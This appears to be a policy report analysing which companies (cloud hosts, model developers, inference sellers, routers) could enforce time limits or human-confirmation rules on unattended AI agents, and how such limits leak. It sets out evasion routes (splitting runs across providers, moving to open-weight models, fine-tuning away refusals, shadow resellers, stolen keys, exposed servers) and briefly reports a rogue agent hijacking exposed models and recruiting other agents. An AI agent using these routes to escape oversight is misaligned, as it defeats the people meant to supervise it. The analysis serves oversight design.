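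| Service | Who runs Claude | Who can review Fable prompts | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, when its safeguards flag them | Microsoft or Anthropic |
| Google (formerly Vertex AI) | Google | Google, with data sharing to Anthropic for Fable 5 | Google |

Google publishes its suspension policy alongside its monitoring rules. For Bedrock and Foundry, the last column is inferred from who holds the customer's account and who runs the model.

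On Bedrock, AWS does not give customers' prompts to the companies that made the models. With an older model such as Opus 4.8, it doesn't keep them either. But Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5 and 5.1. To use either model, according to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them. If a customer's settings forbid this, Bedrock rejects the request.

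That division of labor is only a few months old. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that the only permitted setting sent everything to Anthropic for review. AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and reviews the traffic itself instead of sharing it with Anthropic.

Anthropic kept some influence. It decides which Bedrock customers can use its models with zero data retention. AWS tells public-sector customers that each model developer on Bedrock has its own acceptable use policy, which applies alongside AWS's abuse detection. Anthropic can also withdraw a model from everyone, as it did in June. But to stop one Bedrock customer's unattended agent, it would need AWS to notice the agent first.

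Foundry works almost the other way around. Microsoft handles the customer's identity, access permissions and bill, while Anthropic operates the model and is responsible for processing the data. Customers can choose whether Claude runs on Microsoft's servers or Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Even on Microsoft's servers, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, according to Microsoft documentation cited by InfoQ (2026). The article also quotes someone who works with a large Dutch bank that refuses to use Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

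Microsoft could stop a Foundry customer by closing the account, and Anthropic could do so by refusing the requests. Anthropic can more easily recognize an agent loop because it processes the text.

Claude is unusual among the models on Foundry. Microsoft analyzes prompts and outputs for harmful content and signs of misuse on the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, although some large customers can apply to change this monitoring. Microsoft also hosts and processes the data for many other partners' models. An agent that switches from Claude to GPT within Foundry therefore moves from Anthropic's oversight to Microsoft's, even though its owner still gets one bill.

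Google has the strictest published arrangement of the three, set out in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer run automated checks on the logs, and Google staff may examine what the checks flag. Customers who want Fable 5 must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models, which exempts projects the developer approves.

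Google monitors most of its own models less closely. It logs prompts only after a classifier finds something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. Those customers tend to be large companies, which are likely to run many agents.

If a customer doesn't fix a problem, or the abuse is severe, Google may suspend access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services more generally. The broader suspension could cut off both the model and the server that runs the scaffold. It would also take down the customer's websites and databases, so it is a blunt way to enforce a time limit.

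The cloud company can also control a model's availability in more routine ways. According to Anthropic, the partner decides when a Claude model retires on services that the partner operates, including Google's. The date can differ from the one on Anthropic's own API.

All these systems look for abuse, such as cyberattacks or forbidden content. None of the rules described here limits how long an agent may run or requires a person to supervise it. A company that already scans 30 days of logs could check for these things more easily than one that keeps no logs, but someone would have to tell or pay it to do so.

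### How are the clouds and model companies tied together?

The cloud companies also own stakes in the developers whose models they sell. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google is a shareholder too. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Later funding rounds and Anthropic's stock market listing have changed these stakes.

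Much of the money flows back as orders for computing. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the restructuring and signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon soon afterward. Anthropic committed to $30 billion of Microsoft's services and arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips.

These supply contracts give hosting providers leverage that doesn't involve scaffolds. If a model company runs its models on rented machines, the owner of those machines could in principle stop the models for every customer. That would be even blunter than the June withdrawal of Fable 5, and the cloud company would lose one of its biggest customers, so it would make sense only in an emergency.

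A cloud company that earns money from the server, the tokens and its shares in the model's developer has several reasons not to interrupt a profitable agent. But these ties don't guarantee that the companies will protect one another. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models when it told officials about the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The ties also raise questions about competition, since Google and Amazon sell models of their own.

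Model companies are also moving into hosting. Synergy now ranks SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, as the sixth-largest cloud company, with 3% of the market. Anthropic has 2% and OpenAI about 1%. When an agent runs in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic both supplies the model and hosts the agent loop.

### Is the choice between two control points a real one?

Whether the same company hosts an agent and provides its model API depends on how the agent's owner has set it up. If the scaffold runs on a laptop and calls Anthropic directly, there is no hosting provider to regulate. If it runs on a Hetzner server and calls OpenAI, two unrelated companies are involved, and a regulator has to decide which of them should enforce a rule. If it runs on an AWS server and calls Claude through Bedrock, AWS is both the hosting provider and the model API provider.

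In that third case, the overlap solves one of the host's main problems, which is telling which machines run agents. A scaffold on AWS normally calls Bedrock with credentials that AWS issued to its server, so AWS can trace a suspicious series of requests to that server. It could then refuse the next model call, shut down the server, or do both if the agent had already started a large download. For the same reason, AWS could stop an agent from renting more machines and check its prompts for signs of what the machines were for.

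A regulator would still have to choose between checks on model requests and checks on servers, even when one company can do both. Owning both businesses doesn't make the server records more informative about agents that get their models elsewhere.

The overlap matters most for how a regulator words a restriction. One that applied only to companies that train models would cover Anthropic, which can't see what Bedrock customers' agents do, but not AWS, which can. A restriction would work better if it applied to whichever company receives the requests and runs the model. It would then need to cover only five companies to reach most enterprise spending on closed models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

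Even those five would have trouble enforcing a time limit if each acted separately. An operator could split a long run between providers, as described earlier, without changing models. The agent could start with Claude on Bedrock and continue with Claude on Anthropic's own API, and AWS does not share the contents of the Bedrock portion with Anthropic.

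## How far can open-weight models replace frontier APIs?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed models on general tests. It is further behind in cybersecurity, and probably on long agent jobs too. Many operators could accept a weaker model, but few could afford the hardware to run it themselves. Most operators who left a frontier API (a service that sells access to one of the strongest closed models) would pay another company to run an open-weight model for them. That company could also enforce an autonomy restriction.

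### How big is the gap?

Researchers usually express the gap as a delay. They take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

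These figures depend on the day of measurement. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Release-day figures are therefore smaller than the gap most people face when choosing a model. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other measurements show longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of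 furniture assembly.

Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the test data is public, but by eight to ten months where it is private. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Zhipu placed its earlier GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that the center had written itself. So a lag of three months is probably near the low end for work that doesn't resemble a public test.

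### Why long jobs are harder to match

A small difference in reliability matters more as a job gets longer. Suppose one model makes a mistake that causes the job to fail in 0.2% of turns, and another does so in 0.5%. On a 10-turn job, they succeed 98% and 95% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short test. On a 200-turn job, they succeed 67% and 37% of the time (0.998²⁰⁰ and 0.995²⁰⁰). This exaggerates the effect because real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes, but a weaker model may also be worse at fixing them.

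The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and frontier models on short and long tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For the short tasks, models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow problems, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

In the second, models attacked a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

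AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Only trouble with long plans would also apply to agents doing other kinds of work. But an earlier comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found a lag. On mostly software tasks, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models worked autonomously about as well as the best models of late 2024.

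### From months to hours

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, and an agent might finish an eight-hour task in 40 minutes. An eight-hour time horizon therefore has no direct connection to an eight-hour limit on an agent loop.

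In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If an open-weight model is L months behind, its horizon should be:

27 hours / 2^(L / 3.6)

| Evidence for the lag | Lag in months | Shorter by a factor of | Estimated horizon |
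|---|---|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model in December | 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| General index, average for early 2026 | 4 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| Cybersecurity index | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 hours |
| Private benchmarks | 9 | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |

The calculation's main weakness is the assumption that a lag measured on other tests also holds for METR's tasks. If open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks, as AISI's results suggest, the 15-hour estimate is too high.

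Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids part of this problem by fitting the lag to METR's own data. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models, whose time horizon is 1.74 times as long. That ratio matches Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.3, because time horizons grow more in 4.4 months when progress is faster.

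The time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 15 hours might be 6.5 or 35. The ratio between open and closed models would stay the same, because the error would affect both. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that agents inside OpenAI and Google handle far shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's results suggest.

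An operator can also make up for a weaker model by running it more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 30% chance of finishing a task has a 51% chance over two attempts, slightly better than one attempt by a model with a 50% chance. In an informal online post, louismegatron applied this formula to METR's older data and concluded that Chinese open-weight models run twice could match the best Western ones for less money.

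Repeated attempts help only if they fail for unrelated reasons and something, such as a set of software tests, can recognize the successful one. They don't help if an early failure causes serious damage, such as deleting a customer database. The gap between open-weight and frontier models is therefore easiest to close on tasks whose results can be checked reliably with little effort, which are also the tasks where human supervision adds least.

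### What does it take to run one?

Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights on the download site Hugging Face, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes them as available for independent deployment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* includes instructions for serving the model with vLLM, a free program that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so existing scaffolds can use the model.

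The difficulty is the model's size. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number that *Kimi K3* (Bunea, 2026) gives for its predecessor. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 1.56 TB of memory in a four-bit format, and K3.1 Pro should need about the same. Nvidia's B200, a data center GPU, has 192 GB of memory, so the parameters alone would require nine of them. In practice, that means two standard servers with eight GPUs each. The newer B300 has 288 GB, so one server with eight of them could hold the model.

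Rental rates for a B200 vary widely, but at an illustrative $4 an hour, sixteen of them would cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. If the model wrote the 200,000 tokens in the 200-turn job at 50 tokens a second, the job would take about 1.1 hours and cost $71, not counting the time to load the model. Fable 5.2, a better model, would do the same job for about $14, including cached input and the maximum output, so renting the cluster for one agent would cost about five times as much.

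A cluster makes sense when it serves many agents at once. Companies such as Fireworks and Together run open-weight models on shared GPUs and charge by the token. Moonshot also sells K3.1 Pro through its own API, for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is a quarter of Fable 5.2's price and half of Opus 5.5's, but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's. An operator would therefore save money by switching to K3.1 Pro from Anthropic's strongest models, but not from GPT-6.1 Sol.

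Some open-weight models are cheaper to run than frontier models. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model did worse on those networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller closed model released seven months earlier.

Someone who wants to own the hardware can choose a smaller model. In January 2026, Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, an older model with a trillion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The website Alpha Insights reports that the model produced 24 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the output for the 200-turn job would take 2.3 hours. Each computer launched at about $9,500 in that configuration, so the pair would cost roughly as much as 1,350 such jobs on Fable 5.2, or one job a day for nearly four years.

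That setup would also be far behind the frontier. Epoch AI scores K2.5 between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025. Newer models do better on modest hardware but are still well behind the frontier. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best open-weight model that could run on one server was ten points behind, and the best that could run on a single GPU was 23 points behind.

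### How much do people already use them?

In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens were open-weight, according to Mozilla. Chinese developers built seven of the eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however, because a company with a large OpenAI or Anthropic contract has little reason to send its traffic through OpenRouter. Among the enterprises in Menlo Ventures' survey, open-weight models accounted for only 19% of tokens.

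OpenRouter is also small compared with the companies that run open-weight models. Fireworks handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled in late March, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenRouter handled about 29 trillion in the whole week of June 9. Fireworks' volume is hard to reconcile with a 19% share of enterprise tokens. A few software companies with enormous traffic may buy much of it, and a survey of ordinary businesses could easily miss them.

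Mozilla also surveyed developers with the research company SlashData. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its survey found that developers got closed models into production more often, by 12 percentage points. Developers most often named infrastructure costs as an obstacle to using open models (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

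The half of developers who already use both open and closed models matter most for an autonomy restriction. They have accounts, working code and some experience with an alternative, so they could move an agent quickly. The 21% who use only closed models would have more to learn, though buying from an inference seller would spare them most of the infrastructure problems.

### Who could still stop the agent?

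Moving to an open-weight model takes control away from the model's developer. AISI explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The developer also can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

The developer can still decide what the model learns before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights. Moonshot could similarly train a model to stop and ask for approval. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and AISI notes that this often easily reverses its training to refuse requests. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, also warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

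Some developers hardly try to build such safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The company that runs the model has much more control. Four ways of running an agent show where it ends up:

| How the operator gets a model | Who can read the requests | Who can stop the model | What the operator gives up |
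|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier API | The company running the closed model | The same company | Nothing |
| Open-weight model from an inference seller | The seller | The seller | About three months of capability, possibly more on long jobs |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | Normally only the operator | The GPU host | The same capability, plus high costs for a single agent |
| Open-weight model on owned hardware | Only the operator | No outside company | Money for a cluster, or much more capability on a small machine |

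For enforcement purposes, a company that sells inference is a model API provider. Fireworks could count tool calls, require confirmation or close an account just as Anthropic could, if the rule covered companies that run models as well as those that train them.

Inference sellers are still weaker control points than the developers of closed models, because they sell the same models as one another. If one seller restricts K3.1 Pro, an operator can switch to another seller of the identical model within a few minutes, whereas an operator who leaves Anthropic over a restriction on Fable has to accept a different model. To be effective, a restriction on K3.1 Pro would have to bind all the sellers at once, and some are in other countries. An American rule would not easily reach Moonshot's own API in China, for example.

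An operator who couldn't find a willing seller could rent GPUs to run an open-weight model. The GPU host wouldn't see the requests, but it would notice a customer who wanted 16 of the most powerful GPUs for months. Such customers are far rarer than people renting $6 servers, so a host could ask each one what the machines were for. It could also require anyone who used them to serve a model to others to apply the same restriction as other sellers.

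Only users who own their hardware can run a model without depending on any outside company. For a model as large as K3.1 Pro, that is realistic mainly for big companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals. An individual can own enough hardware to run a smaller model, and no company could then restrict its use. For now, few users can run a near-frontier model outside the control of other companies, and most of them are organizations with legal departments.

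### Does an escapable restriction still work?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that Anthropic's decision to limit access to its best hacking model is pointless because freely available open-weight models have closed the gap. Later evidence supports part of this argument. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Restricting access to Claude or GPT would not have prevented this.

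Others argue that a delay can be valuable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Defenders in the limited release found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was defending its own decision, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, also describes the gap as preparation time.

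The argument for delay is weaker for autonomy. Limiting access to Mythos helped because defenders used the model to repair software while attackers waited for access. Restricting autonomy gives nobody a tool for making repairs. It would delay unattended use of each new level of capability by a few months, which would help only if somebody used that time for other work, such as developing better ways to detect attacks by agents.

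The delay would, however, repeat with each new generation of models. Keeping unattended agents three to seven months behind supervised ones could be useful for as long as the gap lasts if the danger comes from an agent being stronger than the systems defending against it. But if the danger comes from agents reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a poorly protected hospital, the benefit ends as soon as open-weight models reach that level.

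The restriction could also work well on people who aren't trying to escape it. A careless operator, like the one whose agent ran up a $6,531 Amazon bill, would probably keep the scaffold's default model. But even ordinary users change settings for convenience. Many experienced Claude Code users turned off step-by-step approval, and choosing another model is about as easy in many scaffolds.

Customer retention can be a misleading measure of whether an autonomy restriction works. Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls had some human involvement. If a restriction led half of the other 27% to move to open-weight models, Anthropic would still keep about 86% of its tool calls, mostly from supervised agents that the restriction hardly affected, but the restriction would miss half of the calls it was meant to cover.

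So an API restriction is likely to be effective for most agents and for nearly all work that needs the best model. It would be much less effective for unattended jobs that a slightly weaker model can do. Those jobs may be less dangerous on average, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that a slightly weaker model can still be dangerous.

### Would restrictions speed up the move?

A restriction would make it more expensive to stay with a frontier API. Under the confirmation scheme described earlier, the 200-turn job needs three approvals. If each takes five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, the approvals cost $15, which slightly more than doubles the job's $14 cost on Fable 5.2. That excludes any hours the agent spends waiting for a person to respond. K3.1 Pro's lower price would already tempt some operators, and avoiding the approvals would more than double the saving.

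An autonomy restriction on closed models would fall hardest on repetitive automation, where they are already weakest, because people rarely want to approve every step of repetitive work. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter about open AI models, predicts that open models will gain share in this market. An earlier Interconnects article explains that many users still pay for closed models because these models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Users with those tasks would have a better reason to tolerate approvals.

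OpenRouter's traffic shifted only modestly after the Fable 5 suspension, which suggests that customers don't rush to leave at the first inconvenience. But this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent rule, because the suspension was short and affected only two models. An autonomy restriction might cover every frontier model with no end date, which would give businesses time to test alternatives and a lasting reason to do so.

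API restrictions could also help open-weight models improve by sending customers to them. Interconnects predicts that success in automation will attract more investment in efficient, specialized open models. If restrictions sent more revenue to companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu, they could train better models and reduce the lag behind frontier models that makes an API restriction useful. It is hard to say how large this effect would be, because these developers were releasing strong models before anyone restricted agents' autonomy, and much of the extra money would go to companies that sell inference, which don't have to pay the developer unless the model's license requires it.

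The incentive to leave would be smaller if inference sellers had to apply the same restriction. An operator could then avoid paying for approvals only by finding a seller the rule doesn't cover, renting a cluster, or buying hardware. For someone running one agent, it wouldn't be worth spending $71 on GPU time to avoid $15 in approvals. For a company running hundreds of agents at once, the cluster would cost much less per job, and the approvals could easily cost more than the GPUs.

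## How does access leak through resellers, routers and stolen keys?

A ban on one account stops an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach a model. Its operator may be able to buy access to the same model from a service that forwards requests through its own account, or use a key stolen from another customer. Some operators run agents using open-weight models hosted on other people's unprotected servers. Model companies can do a lot about forwarding services and something about stolen keys, but they have no control over those servers.

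### What the provider loses when requests arrive pooled

Intermediaries such as OpenRouter pass their customers' requests to other companies' models. According to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, OpenRouter offers more than 300 models at the model companies' own prices and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit. The payments company Stripe announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

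A scaffold that uses an intermediary sends its requests to the intermediary instead of the model company. The intermediary charges the customer, chooses a company that runs the requested model, forwards the request and returns the reply. Some intermediaries forward requests with the customer's own key, so the model company still knows whose account it is serving. If the intermediary uses its own key, the model company receives requests from thousands of customers under one account.

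When requests come through an intermediary, the model API provider can still read each one, run classifiers on it and count the tool calls in its history. But it no longer knows which requests come from the same customer, where that customer is, or whether it banned the same person last week. Per-account limits also stop making sense, because many customers share one account. If an intermediary's customers run 1,000 agents that each make a tool call every ten seconds, a rule requiring human confirmation after every 50 calls on the account would apply twice a second.

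A timer based on a hash of each loop's opening text could still work, because it doesn't depend on the account. It could stop one loop, but the provider wouldn't know if the same person started another.

Pooling also makes bans less precise. Huxiu points out that a provider that sees only a shared key can act only against the whole key, which punishes customers who did nothing wrong. OpenAI partly addresses this with the user identifier mentioned earlier, which can be a hashed email address. But OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers without requiring them, and it leaves the intermediary to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

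### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone who runs a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to obtain "prior review and approval". OpenAI announced the requirement on October 21, 2026, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that it took effect on November 20.

An application doesn't need approval just because OpenAI's models power some of its features. A travel website with a GPT chatbot is therefore exempt, but a router that sells access to GPT needs approval. A coding product that lets users choose GPT and send it almost any instruction is harder to classify, because it has its own features but gives users nearly direct access, and the policy does not define "directly".

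Approved services take on some of OpenAI's enforcement work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that they must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse, address any concerns and align enforcement across their services. Huxiu takes the last requirement to mean that a customer banned from one service should not be able to continue on another. The identifiers in OpenAI's guide would not be enough for this, because two services would produce the same identifier for a customer only if they hashed the same email address in the same way.

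According to Huxiu, OpenAI's announcement distinguishes safeguards trained into a model from those that depend on the systems and people around it. A model trained to ask before deleting data will behave much the same way through any intermediary. But monitoring and investigations work less well when the company doing them can't identify the customer, a problem the approval rule is meant to address.

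The new policy also includes a narrow restriction on autonomy, which forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, medicine, employment and critical infrastructure. An approved intermediary could help enforce this because it knows its customers and can follow their requests over time. It would still have trouble confirming that a person had reviewed an action, for the same reasons as OpenAI.

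Some intermediaries may find the conditions hard to meet. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched one called b.ai in May 2026, with anonymous payment as a selling point. Huxiu reports that by early July it had more than 2 million users and handled up to 18.7 billion tokens a day. That peak would cover almost 900 of the 200-turn jobs, but is only about 0.5% of OpenRouter's average daily traffic in the week of June 9. Huxiu argues that b.ai must either change substantially or give up GPT, because it can't easily investigate customers it doesn't know.

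OpenAI could have banned resale altogether. Huxiu suggests that it didn't because many of these customers would switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model on the same service, and because approved intermediaries will take on part of the policing. Huxiu is speculating about OpenAI's motives, but the first reason is plausible, since changing models on a router takes almost no effort.

### Anthropic's rule on location and ownership

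Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits input to Claude, including people who reach it through cloud companies, authorized resellers or another company's product. Anthropic announced the new policy on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12.

Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy bars the use of Claude in unsupported regions such as China, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). It also bars any organization that is headquartered or legally registered in such a region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there. A German company would therefore lose access if a Beijing firm owned 60% of it, even if all its staff worked in Germany.

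Some Russian media treated this as a new ban in November, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the ownership rule dates from 2025. Anthropic's original announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, set the threshold at more than 50% direct or indirect ownership. The company was concerned partly about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of this year's changes as clarifications, but it also mentions new controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

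Enforcement seems uneven so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic may check a customer's identity after someone uses Claude from an unsupported region. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. These self-reports show little about how often the checks succeed. A passport also doesn't show who owns a company.

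Anthropic's rule would be nearly impossible to apply to pooled requests unless the intermediary checked its own customers. OpenAI's approval process could provide that kind of check, although OpenAI designed it for other purposes. Neither company's rule limits how long an agent may run.

### What unofficial resellers actually sell

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on unofficial resale. It studies "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models under their own credentials, ignore the model companies' regional limits and don't disclose where they send requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which documents its routing, and official cloud channels such as Microsoft's.

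To find these services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. They identified 92 projects that used language model APIs, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. In total, they found 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

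Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through three of the more popular services. They ran every experiment three times and compared each service's answers with those from the official API. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through all three resellers. The 47% difference repeated in news reports is the largest in the study, not the average. In the safety tests, measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high.

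The researchers also tried to identify each model by its "fingerprint", comparing its answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (46%) failed this test, another three differed substantially from the official version, and ten passed.

A failed fingerprint test does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. A drop in exam scores is even weaker evidence, since the service might have been unstable or altered the requests. Zhang and colleagues also warn against applying their results to the other 14 services, and they tested no Claude models. Still, the results suggest that the volume of unofficial sales overstates how much access leaks, because someone who buys "GPT-5" to escape a restriction and receives a weaker model has only partly escaped it.

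Resellers can endanger their customers too. According to Huxiu's summary, another paper, *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal decoy Amazon credentials and one took cryptocurrency. The risk is especially serious for an unattended agent, because a scaffold normally carries out whatever tool call the intermediary returns.

### Stolen keys and exposed servers

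Unofficial resale overlaps with theft. Huxiu reports that some sellers charge 5% to 30% of official prices, and attributes the low prices partly to stolen and leaked accounts. At those prices, the 200-turn job that costs about $14 on Fable 5.2 would cost between $0.70 and $4.20.

The security company Sysdig calls the theft of model access "LLMjacking". In 2024, it estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, according to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026). This modeled worst case is about what the 16-GPU cluster for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost for a month. Clark also reports that by 2025 a black market was handling billions of stolen tokens.

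Access can also leak without anyone stealing a model company's key, when people run open-weight models on servers that they leave open to anyone on the internet. Clark cites independent researchers who counted roughly 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries, all running the same popular program. The count does not show how many of the servers have enough memory for a capable model or how many strangers are already using them.

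On June 12, 2026, Sysdig observed someone using one of these servers to run an automated hacking tool. The session lasted about eight and a half hours, slightly longer than the eight-hour limit this comparison uses as an example. No company could have enforced such a limit, because the server had no billing, quotas or customer accounts. However, the tool's instructions changed repeatedly during the session, so a person was probably working on it for at least part of that time.

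The tool attacked only private practice systems, and Clark acknowledges that its purpose is unclear. The open-weight models it requested were small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for K3.1 Pro. This kind of access is free and hard to trace, but the models are much less capable than those available through a frontier API.

In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that looked for exposed models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

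### Who can close each leak?

| Source of access | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approved intermediary | The intermediary or the model company | The model company depends on the intermediary to identify customers |
| Unofficial reseller | The model company, by closing the accounts that supply it | The reseller may obtain new accounts |
| Stolen key | The key's owner, or the company that issued it | Somebody has to notice the theft |
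| Exposed server | The server's owner or its hosting provider | The owner usually isn't watching |

A model company has the most control over approved intermediaries, because they want to keep their approval and have a business to lose. If OpenAI required confirmation after every 50 tool calls, it could make each router apply the rule to individual customers.

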